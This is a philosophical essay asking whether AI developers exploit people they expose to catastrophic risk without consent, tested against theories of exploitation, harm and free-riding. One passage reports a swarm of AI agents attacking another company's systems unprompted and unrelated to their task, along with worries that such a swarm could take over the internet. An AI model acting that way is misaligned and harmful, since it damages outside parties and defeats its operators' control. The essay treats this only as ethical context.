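# Exploitation theory and risks imposed without consent

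## Exploitation, imposed risk and the case of AI

In moral and political philosophy, to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them for one's own benefit. Medieval theologians accused moneylenders of something like this, Marx accused factory owners of it, and critics today make the same charge against sweatshops and against drug companies that run trials in poor countries. In most of the cases philosophers now discuss, two sides make a deal that benefits both, but one gains less than it should.

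The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say openly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and they earn money by developing it further. The catastrophe would harm billions of people who never agreed to the risk, many of whom have never used the product. Philosophers developed the theory of exploitation for unfair bargains, so it may not show that the companies exploit these people, since nobody bargained. If it doesn't, the people in danger may still have another kind of complaint, or they may have a weaker one than they think.

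### The hiker and the water

Profiting from someone else's weakness is not always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a chess player who exploits a hole in his opponent's defence, for which nobody blames him. Taking advantage of someone is wrong when it is unfair, but philosophers disagree about what makes it unfair and where to look for the unfairness.

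*Transactional exploitation* occurs in a particular interaction between identifiable parties, such as a factory and the workers it underpays. *Structural exploitation* lies in the rules or institutions under which people interact. Marx's complaint about capitalism was partly structural: workers who own no factories or land must sell their labour to somebody who does, and changing employers doesn't alter that. The two often occur together, since a system can leave people vulnerable and a particular employer can then take advantage of their vulnerability.

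Philosophers also divide exploitation by its effect on the victim. *Harmful exploitation*, such as slavery, leaves her worse off than she would have been without the interaction. *Mutually beneficial exploitation* leaves both sides better off, but on unfair terms. It isn't obvious that this second kind exists, and the usual argument for it uses the example of a hiker lost in the desert.

Suppose a woman will die without water, and a stranger sells her a bottle for $1,000. She values her life at $1 million, and the bottle is worth almost nothing to him. He has taken unfair advantage of her, even though both of them gain from the exchange and neither would want to undo it.

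Whether the hiker lost by the deal depends on the *baseline*, the situation with which her position is compared. She gained $999,000 compared with no deal, but she is $990 worse off than she would have been under a fair deal at a price of, say, $10. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 work still frames much of the debate, thought the choice of baseline matters little, because the seller acted wrongly under either description. That seems right for the hiker. The choice is harder to dismiss with an imposed risk, because there was no deal and so no price that could be too high.

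The *surplus* is the total amount the parties gain from an interaction compared with having no interaction, here about $1 million. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article points out, 99.9% of it goes to the dying hiker. Exploiting someone therefore can't just mean taking the larger part of the surplus, or she would be exploiting the man with the water. Something else must make his price unfair, and philosophers have not agreed on what it is.

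Theorists chose cases like this one deliberately. Harmful exploitation usually involves fraud or coercion, the victim usually hasn't consented, and the harm alone may explain what is wrong. The hiker, however, agreed to the sale and came out ahead, so whatever is wrong with it must be the unfairness. This is a sensible way to isolate unfairness, but it has led theorists to give less thought to victims who never agreed to anything. They dispute whether such people count as exploited at all.

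### A danger without a deal

*Risk imposition* is an act that raises another person's chance of harm. A man who drives home drunk imposes a risk on everyone along the road. These people are *the exposed*, whether or not he hits anyone. He offers them nothing, asks them for nothing, and probably never learns who they were.

People exposed to a risk may have different complaints against the person who endangers them. He may exploit them, which means getting something out of them unfairly. He may merely harm them, as when a careless driver breaks a pedestrian's leg. The driver owes her a good deal, but he was not using her, and her complaint is about the injury. He may also wrong them in some way that involves neither an unfair gain nor a loss.

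An example makes that last category easier to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article contrasts medical students, whose teachers allegedly insult and belittle them, with medical interns, who allegedly work long hours for low pay. Hospitals or patients gain from the interns' cheap labour, so it makes sense to call this exploitation. Nobody gains in any ordinary sense from insulting the students, so they have a real grievance, but not one of exploitation. Such abuse may also do lasting harm, but an insult can wrong even someone who is unharmed by it.

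The three verdicts can overlap (a slaveholder both harms and exploits), but they call for different remedies. Giving people part of the AI industry's profits would directly address the problem if it is that the public gets too small a share. It is much less clear that this would help if the problem is that a few firms are gambling with other people's lives.

### Who creates the risk, and what they say about it

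A few companies develop the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. Their leaders do not deny the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He wrote the essay partly in response to an incident that summer, in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and the attack was unrelated to their task.

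No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is a small but real example of imposed risk, because OpenAI ran the agents and they attacked a company that had not agreed to bear the risk.

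Anthropic described the danger again when it applied to sell shares to the public. Of the filing's 335 pages, 93 describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company is expected to be worth more than $1 trillion, according to the same report. Companies have to disclose such risks so that investors can decide whether the possible return is worth the risk, but people who aren't being asked to invest have no offer to accept or decline, even though they can read the same pages.

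The developers seem uneasy about this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Amodei similarly writes in his essay that "society must have a say". Neither man concludes that development should stop until society has had that say. In a sequel two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop the technology first, the benefits are great, and he thinks careful developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is a serious defence of going ahead, and it may be correct, but it still leaves Anthropic to judge whether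 other people should bear the risk.

### What 272 experts thought

The developers' statements are a poor measure of the risk because the companies have reasons both to play it down and to play it up. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the spread of the others' answers and their reasons, and then answer again. The survey ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

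The survey covered 24 kinds of risk. For each risk they had relevant knowledge of, experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they take the cost-effective ones. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

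Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest average estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The averages were 18.0% for the concentration of power and 16.6% for reckless competition between developers. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimates fell to 7% for competition and 12% each for dangerous capabilities and weapons, but no risk fell below 5%.

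Amodei's internet takeover would count as a catastrophe on this scale without killing anybody, so a 20% chance of catastrophe means a much smaller chance of extinction. One cannot add the 18 figures together, because the catastrophes probably overlap. Saeri and colleagues concede that their experts specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold for catastrophe at around 800 million deaths have produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

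The experts rated seven groups on a five-point scale for vulnerability to AI risks and responsibility for addressing them, and these results are the more useful ones for the question of exploitation. AI users and people affected by AI, whether or not they use it, received median vulnerability scores of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 3 to 4, mostly because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation. For responsibility, these developers scored 4 to 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies, while the affected public scored 2 to 3 on most risks.

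This gap alone doesn't amount to an accusation of exploitation. Saeri and colleagues note that air passengers and the neighbours of nuclear plants also depend on engineers and regulators to keep them safe. Yet few people think that airlines exploit passengers by flying them. Those industries have binding standards, enforcement and liability, while for AI, Saeri and colleagues write, comparable mechanisms are "nascent or absent".

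### The taxi and the bridge

An airline passenger has also agreed to fly by buying a ticket. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025), a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, uses a taxi ride to illustrate the consent that is missing in the AI case. In his example, you are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You say no.

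Häggström compares the driver with Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, and finds three differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Far more is at stake, because a catastrophe could kill eight billion people. And the driver at least asks, whereas Altman has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The second is debatable, because AI's possible benefits are also far larger than five minutes, but the third is harder to rebut.

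The comparison is too favorable to the developers in one respect. The passengers hired the taxi, so they already have a deal with the driver, and a user of ChatGPT is perhaps in a similar position. Someone who has never used an AI product is more like a sailor on the ship passing under the bridge, who has no deal with the driver.

Suppose the driver doesn't ask. He jumps and the car lands safely. The passengers lose nothing and arrive five minutes early, and the driver can pick up his next fare sooner. Surely they may still be furious with him. But it isn't clear that he exploited them, and after a safe landing it is hard to say that he harmed them.

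Häggström acknowledges that asking eight billion people for consent is difficult. Giving each person a veto would in effect forbid every project that affects large numbers of people, but any weaker requirement would leave some people bearing a risk they refused. He would settle for democratic consent, through elections in which well-informed voters made AI risk a central issue, but he observes that this has not happened.

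### How large the risk has to be

Estimates of the risk differ widely, even among people close to the companies. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He was giving his own view, not the company's, and he rates the risk from today's models as low. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of a disaster from misaligned AI within a single year at "maybe 20 percent", as Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. In 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going very badly, but he now objects to giving such estimates. He writes in the sequel to his essay that building AI is not like rolling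 "grim cosmic dice", because the odds depend on what developers and governments do.

Outsiders also disagree. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton considers a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", though he also says that nobody knows how to estimate it (*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, International Business Times Australia, 2026). Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, suspects that some of the talk could be "PR and marketing" before the companies sell shares (*Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, International Business Times Australia).

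We can address the philosophical question without knowing the exact risk, as long as the risk is not negligible. As an example of a negligible risk, Häggström describes a second taxi driver, whose manoeuvre has a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of killing his passengers. Nobody should object to that, since crossing a street is far more dangerous. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone looks different, because with eight billion people alive that means 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström is wary of arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by huge losses, but he thinks this one deserves very serious weight.

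The low end of the tournament forecasts is well above one in a million. A 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths comes to 80,000 expected deaths over only a few years. Someone who thinks the whole danger is imaginary will reject even this figure and see no imposed risk to discuss. The developers cannot easily take that position. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told the Council no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable. According to IT之家's fuller account, *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, he rejected levels as low as 0.1%.

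## Whether exploitation needs a transaction the victim agreed to

The people exposed to AI risk made no deal with the developers. If exploitation by definition requires a deal, the developers can't be exploiting them, however large the risk and however much the developers earn. Most philosophers don't define exploitation that way, though they write a great deal about consensual bargains. Some set other limits that make it harder to argue that the developers exploit these people.

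### Why bargains get the attention

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, which Wertheimer co-wrote, most philosophers accept that an exploiter takes unfair advantage of the victim and benefits at the victim's expense. This account does not mention the victim's agreement. According to the article, theorists prefer to study mutually beneficial cases because harmful ones are "less ethically puzzling", which would be an odd reason if harmful cases without consent were not exploitation at all.

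Wertheimer widened the concept of exploitation. Allen Buchanan defines it as a harmful use of another person for one's own ends, which fits slavery well. Wertheimer pointed out that some exploitation seems to benefit both sides, as with the hiker's water. Since he claimed this of only some exploitation, slavery still counts as exploitation.

Exploitation that the victim agrees to and benefits from is puzzling because of what philosophers call the *non-worseness claim*. Suppose a factory owner has every right to stay out of a poor country but opens a sweatshop there. The workers agree to his low wages and end up better off than before, and nobody else suffers. It is hard to see how this could be worse than staying away, which would have been permissible. An imposed risk doesn't raise this puzzle, because the people exposed have not agreed to it and may not be better off, and the danger is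 itself a burden on outsiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article treats harmful, non-consensual exploitation as fairly easy to judge. It is wrong at least on its face, and the state has at least an initial case for prohibiting it.

Some accounts of exploitation include stealing a wallet, while others include only consensual deals that benefit both sides. A narrow scope is sometimes only a convenience. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation’s grounding problem*, considers only discrete transactions between an identifiable exploiter and an identifiable victim, and warns that his arguments don't straightforwardly apply to whole economic systems. Nicholas Vrousalis (2017), in *Exploitation*, a survey of the field, says that theorists mostly study how people divide the surplus from exchange. But he starts from a broader definition, on which one person exploits another if he benefits from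 a social relationship with her by taking advantage of her. The relationship has to involve some meaningful causal interaction, but she need not have agreed to it.

### The £3,000 car

Wilkinson (2015), in *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements*, does make consent part of the definition, in a way that helps the case that people exposed to risks without their consent are exploited. He asks whether rich Western couples exploit the Indian women they pay to carry their children. He thinks exploitation has two key components. The victim gets unfairly little or bears an unfairly high burden, and her consent is "defective or invalid".

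To show that exploitation depends on consent as well as unfairness, Wilkinson imagines asking £10,000 for his car, which is close to its market value, and accepting £3,000. Whether the buyer exploited him depends on why he accepted. If he wanted to do the buyer a favour, or couldn't be bothered to look up the price, he was generous or careless, and nobody exploited him. If he accepted because the buyer lied, or because the buyer's brother threatened him, the sale does look like exploitation, and the lie or threat would also invalidate his consent. On this view, a nurse who knowingly takes an underpaid job in a town with one hospital is treated unfairly but not exploited. That verdict is hard to accept, and Wilkinson hedges it by saying only that defective consent is a key element in "at least nearly" all cases.

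His wording implies that the victim gave some sort of consent to an arrangement. A summary of his paper published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, restates the condition as "absent or invalid consent", which seems the better reading. It would be strange if a man could exploit someone by tricking her into a bad deal but could escape the charge by not asking her at all. If anything clears the buyer of the car, it is the seller's willing acceptance, and the people exposed to the risk have accepted nothing. So they meet the condition about consent, and whether they are exploited depends on whether the burden they bear is unfairly high.

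The two components aren't sufficient for exploitation, and Wilkinson says he isn't offering a full theory. A careless driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg imposes an unfair cost on her without her consent, but he doesn't exploit her. The definition must also require that the exploiter gain something.

Even if the developers were exploiting people, that would not settle what they should do. Wilkinson asks us to imagine that 80% of trade between rich and poor countries is exploitative, that nobody can fix this soon, and that stopping the trade would lead to billions of deaths. He thinks it could reasonably be right to let the trade continue. Amodei could defend continuing to develop AI in the same way, by conceding the exploitation and arguing that stopping would be worse.

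Zwolinski (2018), in *Exploitation and Consent*, disagrees with Wilkinson about the definition. He holds that defective consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation, though it may affect how serious the wrong is and what anyone should do about it. An example from Vrousalis supports the claim that it isn't necessary. Charlotte loves Werther, who doesn't care for her. She gives away everything she has to impress him, and he takes the gifts without discouraging her. Vrousalis thinks Werther exploits her even though her consent is free, rational and informed. Wilkinson could call this generosity, but Werther still looks bad. An example from IEET supports the claim that defective consent isn't sufficient. The government picks a woman at random to receive more than €1 billion, which she cannot refuse but which has no other conditions. This doesn't exploit her, even though nobody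 asked for her consent.

This dispute is mainly about people who knowingly agree, such as the nurse and Charlotte, rather than people exposed to a risk without their consent. For Wilkinson, the exposed people's lack of consent meets a requirement for exploitation. Zwolinski has no such requirement, but on his view the lack of consent may make any exploitation worse. Neither view gives a developer reason to think he isn't exploiting these people just because he made no deal with them.

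### What consent takes away

Ferguson asks how a victim's agreement to a division affects their complaint that it is unfair. He doesn't discuss imposed risks, but his answer has implications for people who never agreed to anything.

His starting case is a woman who accepts an unfairly low wage because it is still better than her next best option. He assumes that the unfairness is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning it makes the deal wrong unless something else cancels or outweighs it, and he argues that valid consent does. Consent turns theft into borrowing and an assault into a boxing match, and he sees no reason why it shouldn't do the same for a low wage.

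One reason might be that nobody can give up the right to fair terms. Ferguson tests this against the two main theories of rights. According to the *will theory*, having a right means having the authority to insist on it or waive it, so a right to fair pay that the worker cannot waive makes no sense. According to the *interest theory*, rights protect people's interests, so an unwaivable right is at least possible. A minimum-wage law, for instance, gives workers a claim they can't sign away.

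Ferguson replies that a fair wage serves the worker's interests better than an unfair one, and an unfair wage serves them better than no job. If those interests were strong enough to give her a right against the unfair wage, they should also give her a right against an employer who declines to hire her, since that leaves her even worse off. Yet hardly anyone thinks employers have a general duty to hire. This is the least convincing step in his argument, because he considers only one worker and one offer at a time, whereas a rule that no worker can waive may force employers to make better offers to all of them.

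His appeal to ordinary practice is stronger. He had an old smartwatch that would sell for about $75 on eBay. He considered selling it to his neighbour for $20, but gave it to her instead. If he may sell the watch for $75 and may also give it away, it would be odd if selling it at a price in between necessarily wronged him. People also buy cigarettes and lottery tickets, which tend to leave them worse off, and if they really consent, we generally accept that they have given up any complaint about the harm.

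The unfairness therefore remains wrong only where consent fails. Ferguson thinks consent can fail because of fraud, pressure severe enough to spoil a person's deliberation, or coercion, which he defines as getting someone to do something by threatening an impermissible act. If the seller has a duty to save the dying hiker, he coerces her by threatening to walk away, so her agreement to pay $1,000 doesn't count.

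An unfair price doesn't invalidate consent by itself. Ferguson gives the example of a tenured academic who takes an underpaid side job to pay for her photography. She has a good salary and understands the terms, so her consent is valid. Ferguson says that invalid consent "activates" the wrong of unfairness. If a lie or threat invalidates the consent, it is the primary wrong and the unfair price is secondary, because the exploiter needed the lie or threat to get that price, and the same price would have been permissible with valid consent.

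He says very little about people who gave no consent at all. Some workers in "modern slavery" never assent, and he calls these cases simply slavery and theft of labour. He also says that anyone who engages another person in a non-consensual transaction typically wrongs her. One can take the argument further than he does. If valid consent is what removes a complaint about unfair division, people who never consented keep whatever complaint they had. A developer cannot tell the people exposed to the risk that they accepted its terms, as an employer can tell a well-informed worker.

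This inference has a gap because it doesn't establish that the exposed have a complaint about unfair division. For Ferguson, that complaint arises from a transaction. The employer has a duty to pay the worker fairly only if he hires her. A developer could say that he never transacted with the sailor under the bridge and so never owed him fair terms. Ferguson also distinguishes unfairness between the parties to a deal from the harm it does to outsiders. He uses Robert Nozick's example of Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball player who grows rich because fans willingly pay to watch him. If his wealth gives him too much power over other people, they may object, but he hasn't wronged the fans by taking their money. The exposed are outsiders to the sale between OpenAI and its customers. They may have a very serious complaint, but this part of the theory gives no reason to call it exploitation.

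The absence of a bargain, however, doesn't always excuse the taker. A slave never agreed to a bargain either, and nobody thinks this answers a complaint about unpaid labour. The slaveholder can't deny that he took something from the slave. People exposed to the risk would have to show that the developers take something from them too.

Even if they can show this, the main complaint of the people exposed to the risk would be that developers endangered them without permission, and their share of the proceeds would come second. Similarly, an employer who lies to a worker about her wages has still lied to her, even if he then pays her fairly.

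### Robbers and slaveholders

Perhaps an imposed risk is too much like robbery to be exploitation. Vrousalis uses robbery to challenge the idea that exploiting someone means benefiting from harm done to her without her consent. Suppose a man punches you in the street and runs off with your purse. He benefits, you suffer, and you didn't consent, but we would call this theft. The same is true if he makes you hand over the purse at gunpoint. "Robbers rob", Vrousalis writes. "But they do not, just by dint of robbing, exploit." IEET similarly argues that a boss who holds a cook's finger against a hot stove has assaulted her, and that calling this exploitation would misdescribe it.

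One could reply that the robber does exploit his victim, but we don't mention it because the robbery is so much worse, just as we wouldn't usually mention that a murderer also trespassed. If this were right, the objection would concern only what is worth saying and wouldn't exclude anything from the concept of exploitation.

The reply doesn't hold up well. Slavery is graver than a street robbery, yet people readily call it exploitation, and so does Vrousalis, who says that the mode of exploitation under slavery and feudalism is direct coercion. A man who takes a pound coin from a colleague's desk commits only a trivial wrong, but he still hasn't exploited her. So an ordinary robbery doesn't seem to involve any exploitation for the graver wrong to hide.

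But slavery also shows that lack of consent can't be why robbery isn't exploitation, since slaves don't consent either. The difference may be that the slaveholder uses the slave herself, while the robber only wants his victim's purse. Vrousalis says that exploiters take advantage of features central to a person's life, such as her ability to work or to give birth.

Another possibility is that exploiters rely on some weakness in the victim. Suppose a man does the shopping for his blind neighbour and keeps a pound of her change every week. This is theft, and the sum is as small as the coin on the desk. But he also seems to exploit her, because he counts on her being unable to check. So taking something from a person without her consent can be exploitation if the taker uses her or her inability to protect herself.

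An imposed risk could pass this test, because the people exposed to it cannot refuse it and have little legal protection against it. A developer who goes ahead because nobody can stop him or charge him for it is more like the man with the shopping than the robber. The resemblance is weaker if he would have done the same to people who could protect themselves. The robbery objection therefore doesn't exclude imposed risk, although it shows that harm, gain and a lack of consent are not enough for exploitation.

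Vrousalis has another reason to resist the charge of exploitation. He thinks exploitation is a way of profiting from domination. The exploiter enriches himself by getting his victim to act for reasons that depend on his power over her, as pimps and bosses normally do. People exposed to the risk may be at the developers' mercy, but they don't do anything for the developers. They go to work and raise their children as they would have done anyway, and nobody profits from their obedience. On this theory, the risk alone does not make them victims of exploitation. This is the clearest rejection of the charge among the positions considered here.

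The theory has some trouble with the armed robber, though, because he seems to satisfy its definition of exploitation. His victim hands over her purse because of his power over her, and he is richer as a result. Vrousalis might answer that exploitation means treating someone as a servant, and that holding someone at gunpoint for a minute doesn't do that. He might add that he denied only that robbers exploit *just* by robbing. Both answers are reasonable, but either one makes the boundary between robbery and exploitation less sharp than his slogan suggests.

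### The buyer of the shirt

All these accounts assume some dealings between the exploiter and the victim, even if only a theft. Hartsock and Roark (2019), in *Exploitation without Exchange*, drop that assumption. Their example is a consumer who buys a shirt that a worker made under near slave-like conditions. The two may be far apart in space and time and never interact, but Hartsock and Roark argue that the consumer exploits the worker because he enjoys a benefit at her expense. They hold that the consumer himself does wrong by buying the shirt, and don't shift the blame to the economic system.

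This view is the most promising one for arguing that people exposed to the risk are exploited. OpenAI can exploit a farmer who has never been online, without any contact with her, if it benefits at her expense. But shareholders also benefit from the same risky activity, as does a student who uses ChatGPT to check an essay. If these benefits come at the expense of the people exposed, then shareholders and users are exploiters too, and since they are also exposed, they exploit one another.

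The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article reports Ferguson's worry that if a theory implies exploitation is almost everywhere, there is little point in singling out sweatshops or price gougers. He therefore adds the condition that the exploiter must believe, or ought to have believed, that his gains wrong the other person. This condition might excuse the student, who has probably never thought about it. It is less likely to excuse executives who describe the danger in essays and stock-market filings, although they would say they are acting responsibly and wronging nobody.

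A stranger example suggests that a gain on one side and a loss on the other can't be enough for exploitation. The philosopher Jon Elster imagines two groups of equal size and wealth that don't trade with each other. One group is made up of puritans who work hard, but only as long as they can watch the lazy group and smugly expect its damnation. The lazy group would be better off working more, but it doesn't because it finds the puritans' way of life abhorrent and wrongly blames that way of life on their long hours. So the puritans gain from the lazy group's presence, while the lazy group loses from theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, the economist John Roemer's definition would make the puritans exploiters unless it included a further condition about dominance. That seems wrong, since the puritans take nothing from anybody.

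The shirt is a better case because the treatment that makes the worker suffer also helps make the shirt cheap for the consumer. To use this argument against AI developers, the people exposed to the risk would have to show that the danger to them is part of how the developers make their money, rather than merely accompanying it.

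## Whether developers gain from the people they expose

A developer exploits the people it exposes to risk only if it gains something from them. AI developers make money and put people in danger, but they could do both without exploiting anyone if they would have made the same money no matter who was in danger.

### Why an exploiter has to gain

Exploitation requires gain, which separates it from other ways of treating people badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives the example of an employer who refuses to hire someone because of her race. He wrongs her, but it would be odd to say that he exploits her, because he gains nothing. Discrimination can become exploitative when somebody gains from it. American women who might have become lawyers or doctors once became schoolteachers because the other professions shut them out, and the public got unusually good teachers. The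 article allows that this may have been exploitation, even if nobody intended it.

Marxists argue that employers can pay low wages because there are always unemployed people ready to take the jobs, which means employers profit from the existence of the unemployed. According to the article, however, employers exploit the workers they underpay, not the unemployed who make the low pay possible. So a developer could profit from the existence of some group without exploiting that group.

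Someone who gains unfairly from another person has exploited her even if unforeseen costs later exceed the gain, so a developer can't rebut a charge of exploitation by showing that it spends more than it earns. The article leaves open whether a sweatshop owner exploits people if he works them ruthlessly to make a product that turns out to be worthless. Vrousalis thinks exploitation requires an actual benefit, since otherwise we couldn't tell it from a failed attempt. A man who offers to rescue a drowning child for a million dollars and immediately withdraws the offer has behaved exploitatively without exploiting anyone.

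Vrousalis's general definition of exploitation has three conditions: A benefits, the benefit comes from a social relationship with B, and A gets it by taking advantage of B. AI developers meet the first condition easily enough, but the second is a problem. OpenAI is causally connected to a farmer who has never been online, because a disaster that began at the company could reach her. But the causation runs from the company to the farmer, and OpenAI would have to get something back from her to benefit from the connection.

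### What an exploiter uses

The third condition raises the question of what an exploiter takes advantage of. Joel Feinberg answered that it is a person's traits or circumstances. A con man, for instance, might use a widow's trusting nature or her recent bereavement. Robert Goodin distinguished exploiting a situation from exploiting a person, which he thought involves pressing an advantage against someone whom one ought to protect because she is vulnerable.

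Allen Wood pointed out that exploiters often use two things at once. A factory owner exploits a worker's poverty, which gives him power over her, to exploit her labour, which makes him money. Vrousalis draws the same distinction with a pimp who takes advantage of a prostitute's poverty to exploit her sexual power, which is what he sells.

The first of these is easy to find in the AI case, because people exposed to the risk cannot refuse it or escape it by going elsewhere. The second is much harder to find. The farmer doesn't work for OpenAI or buy anything from it, and nothing about her seems to correspond to the worker's labour.

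### Taking the farmer away

Suppose that the farmer, and everyone else who has no dealings with AI companies, had never existed. OpenAI would still train the same models and sell the same subscriptions. If a sweatshop owner had no workers and could not hire others, he would have no shirts to sell. If the blind man in the earlier example had never lived next door, his neighbour would have no change to pocket. These exploiters need their victims, but OpenAI apparently doesn't need the farmer, so it endangers her without using her.

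This *removal test* is the most serious objection to calling the developers exploiters. It needs refining, because many of the exposed are also customers, employees or investors, and removing all of them would remove the profits too. A better version leaves everyone in place and removes only the exposure. If people were immune to anything an AI system might do, they could still pay for ChatGPT, and OpenAI would earn at least as much as it does now. It would probably earn more, since it could stop spending money on safety. People's vulnerability to AI therefore seems to be a nuisance to the developers, rather than something they rely on as a sweatshop owner relies on his workers' poverty.

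The test can't be a complete account of exploitation. Employers would have to raise wages if the unemployed disappeared, and Elster's puritans would stop working if they had no lazy people to look down on, yet neither the unemployed nor the lazy seem to be exploited. So needing a group doesn't prove that someone exploits it. The objection requires only that someone who doesn't need a group can't be exploiting it.

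### Bombers and guinea pigs

In a 1989 paper on the ethics of intended harm, Warren Quinn distinguished two ways of deliberately involving people in a plan that harms them. He called harm *opportunistic* when the plan needs the victims to be there, as when a bomber kills civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. In *eliminative* harm, the person causing it would rather the victim weren't there, as when someone kills a man who is blocking the only way out of a cave. Quinn thought opportunistic harm somewhat harder to justify, an idea close to Kant's ban on using people merely as means.

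Harming people as a side effect is neither of these. Suppose a pilot bombs a weapons factory knowing that the explosion will kill the people living next to it. He doesn't need them to be there or to be gone, and he would have flown the same mission with an easier conscience if they had all moved away. People exposed to AI risk appear to be in the same position as these neighbours. The developers' plans don't depend on them in either of Quinn's ways, though their deaths would be no less terrible.

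A developer's actions could change this. In another of Quinn's examples, doctors facing a new disease leave the most stubborn cases untreated to learn from watching the illness. These doctors use their patients, whereas doctors who leave the same patients untreated because the medicine is running out do not. A developer that released an unfinished system to learn from the accidents would be using the public as the first doctors use their patients. A company that fought a safety law because public caution was slowing it down would be treating the public as an obstacle. But these complaints would be about particular decisions, and most of the risk would exist without those decisions.

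### Somewhere to put the sludge

Nozick provides material for a reply in a footnote to his 1974 discussion of compensation, where he asks why people shouldn't be free to infringe each other's rights as long as they pay for the loss. He rejects the suggestion that someone who uses another person's property as an input to production should pay the market price for it, while someone who damages it as a side effect need only pay for the damage. His reason is that a dumping ground for side effects is also a resource, which people can price and sell.

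Suppose a tannery produces a lorryload of foul sludge every week. It can rent a pit for $1,000 a week or tip the sludge over a neighbour's fence for nothing. The sludge is only a side effect of making leather, and the tannery has no interest in the neighbour, but dumping the sludge on his land saves the tannery $1,000 a week.

A developer can reduce the danger its systems pose by testing them for longer, guarding them better or not building the most dangerous ones, all of which cost money. Or it can leave the danger with whoever happens to be exposed. Those people then do something valuable for the developer without having agreed to it, because they bear a risk that the developer would otherwise have had to pay to remove or pay someone to accept.

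The removal test, which asks whether the tannery would be worse off if its neighbour had never existed, seems to miss some gains. The tannery would not be worse off, since it could have tipped its sludge onto empty land, also for nothing. But the same reasoning applies to a man who grazes his sheep every night on a widow's meadow without asking her. If she had never existed, the meadow would have belonged to nobody, and he could have grazed his sheep there freely. Yet he is plainly getting free grazing from her. The test goes wrong because removing the owner also removes her claim to be paid.

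The dispute is about the baseline. Vrousalis measures an exploiter's benefit against what would happen without the transaction. In the sweatshop case, the owner has no shirts whether the workers don't exist or he leaves them alone. The tannery, however, pays nothing if the neighbour doesn't exist and $1,000 a week if it leaves him alone. Leaving someone alone is surely the more natural way to understand having no transaction with him. Against that baseline, the tannery gains $1,000 a week from its neighbour, and an AI developer gains whatever it saves by leaving the risk with other people.

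On this reply, the developer uses the people exposed as a place to put the risk, which corresponds to the use of the worker's labour in Wood's example. Their inability to refuse the risk or charge for bearing it corresponds to the worker's poverty.

But all this assumes that the neighbour has a right to keep the sludge off his land. If he didn't, the tannery would not need his permission and would save nothing by not paying for it. Landowners fairly clearly have such a right, but it is less clear that people have a similar right not to be put at risk, especially since everyone puts others at some small risk every day. So the reply shows only that if developers wrong the people they expose, they can profit from the wrong, even though the danger is a side effect.

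### The lighthouse and the chimney

David Gauthier's distinction between free-riders and parasites in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) helps to classify this gain. A *free-rider* gets a benefit without paying for it, like a shipowner who steers by a lighthouse that other shipowners built, at no extra cost to them. A *parasite* gets a benefit by shifting its cost onto somebody else, like a factory owner who saves money on waste disposal by sending his smoke over the town. An AI company is a free-rider if it reads its rivals' published safety research without doing any of its own, and a parasite if it saves money by leaving the public exposed to a danger.

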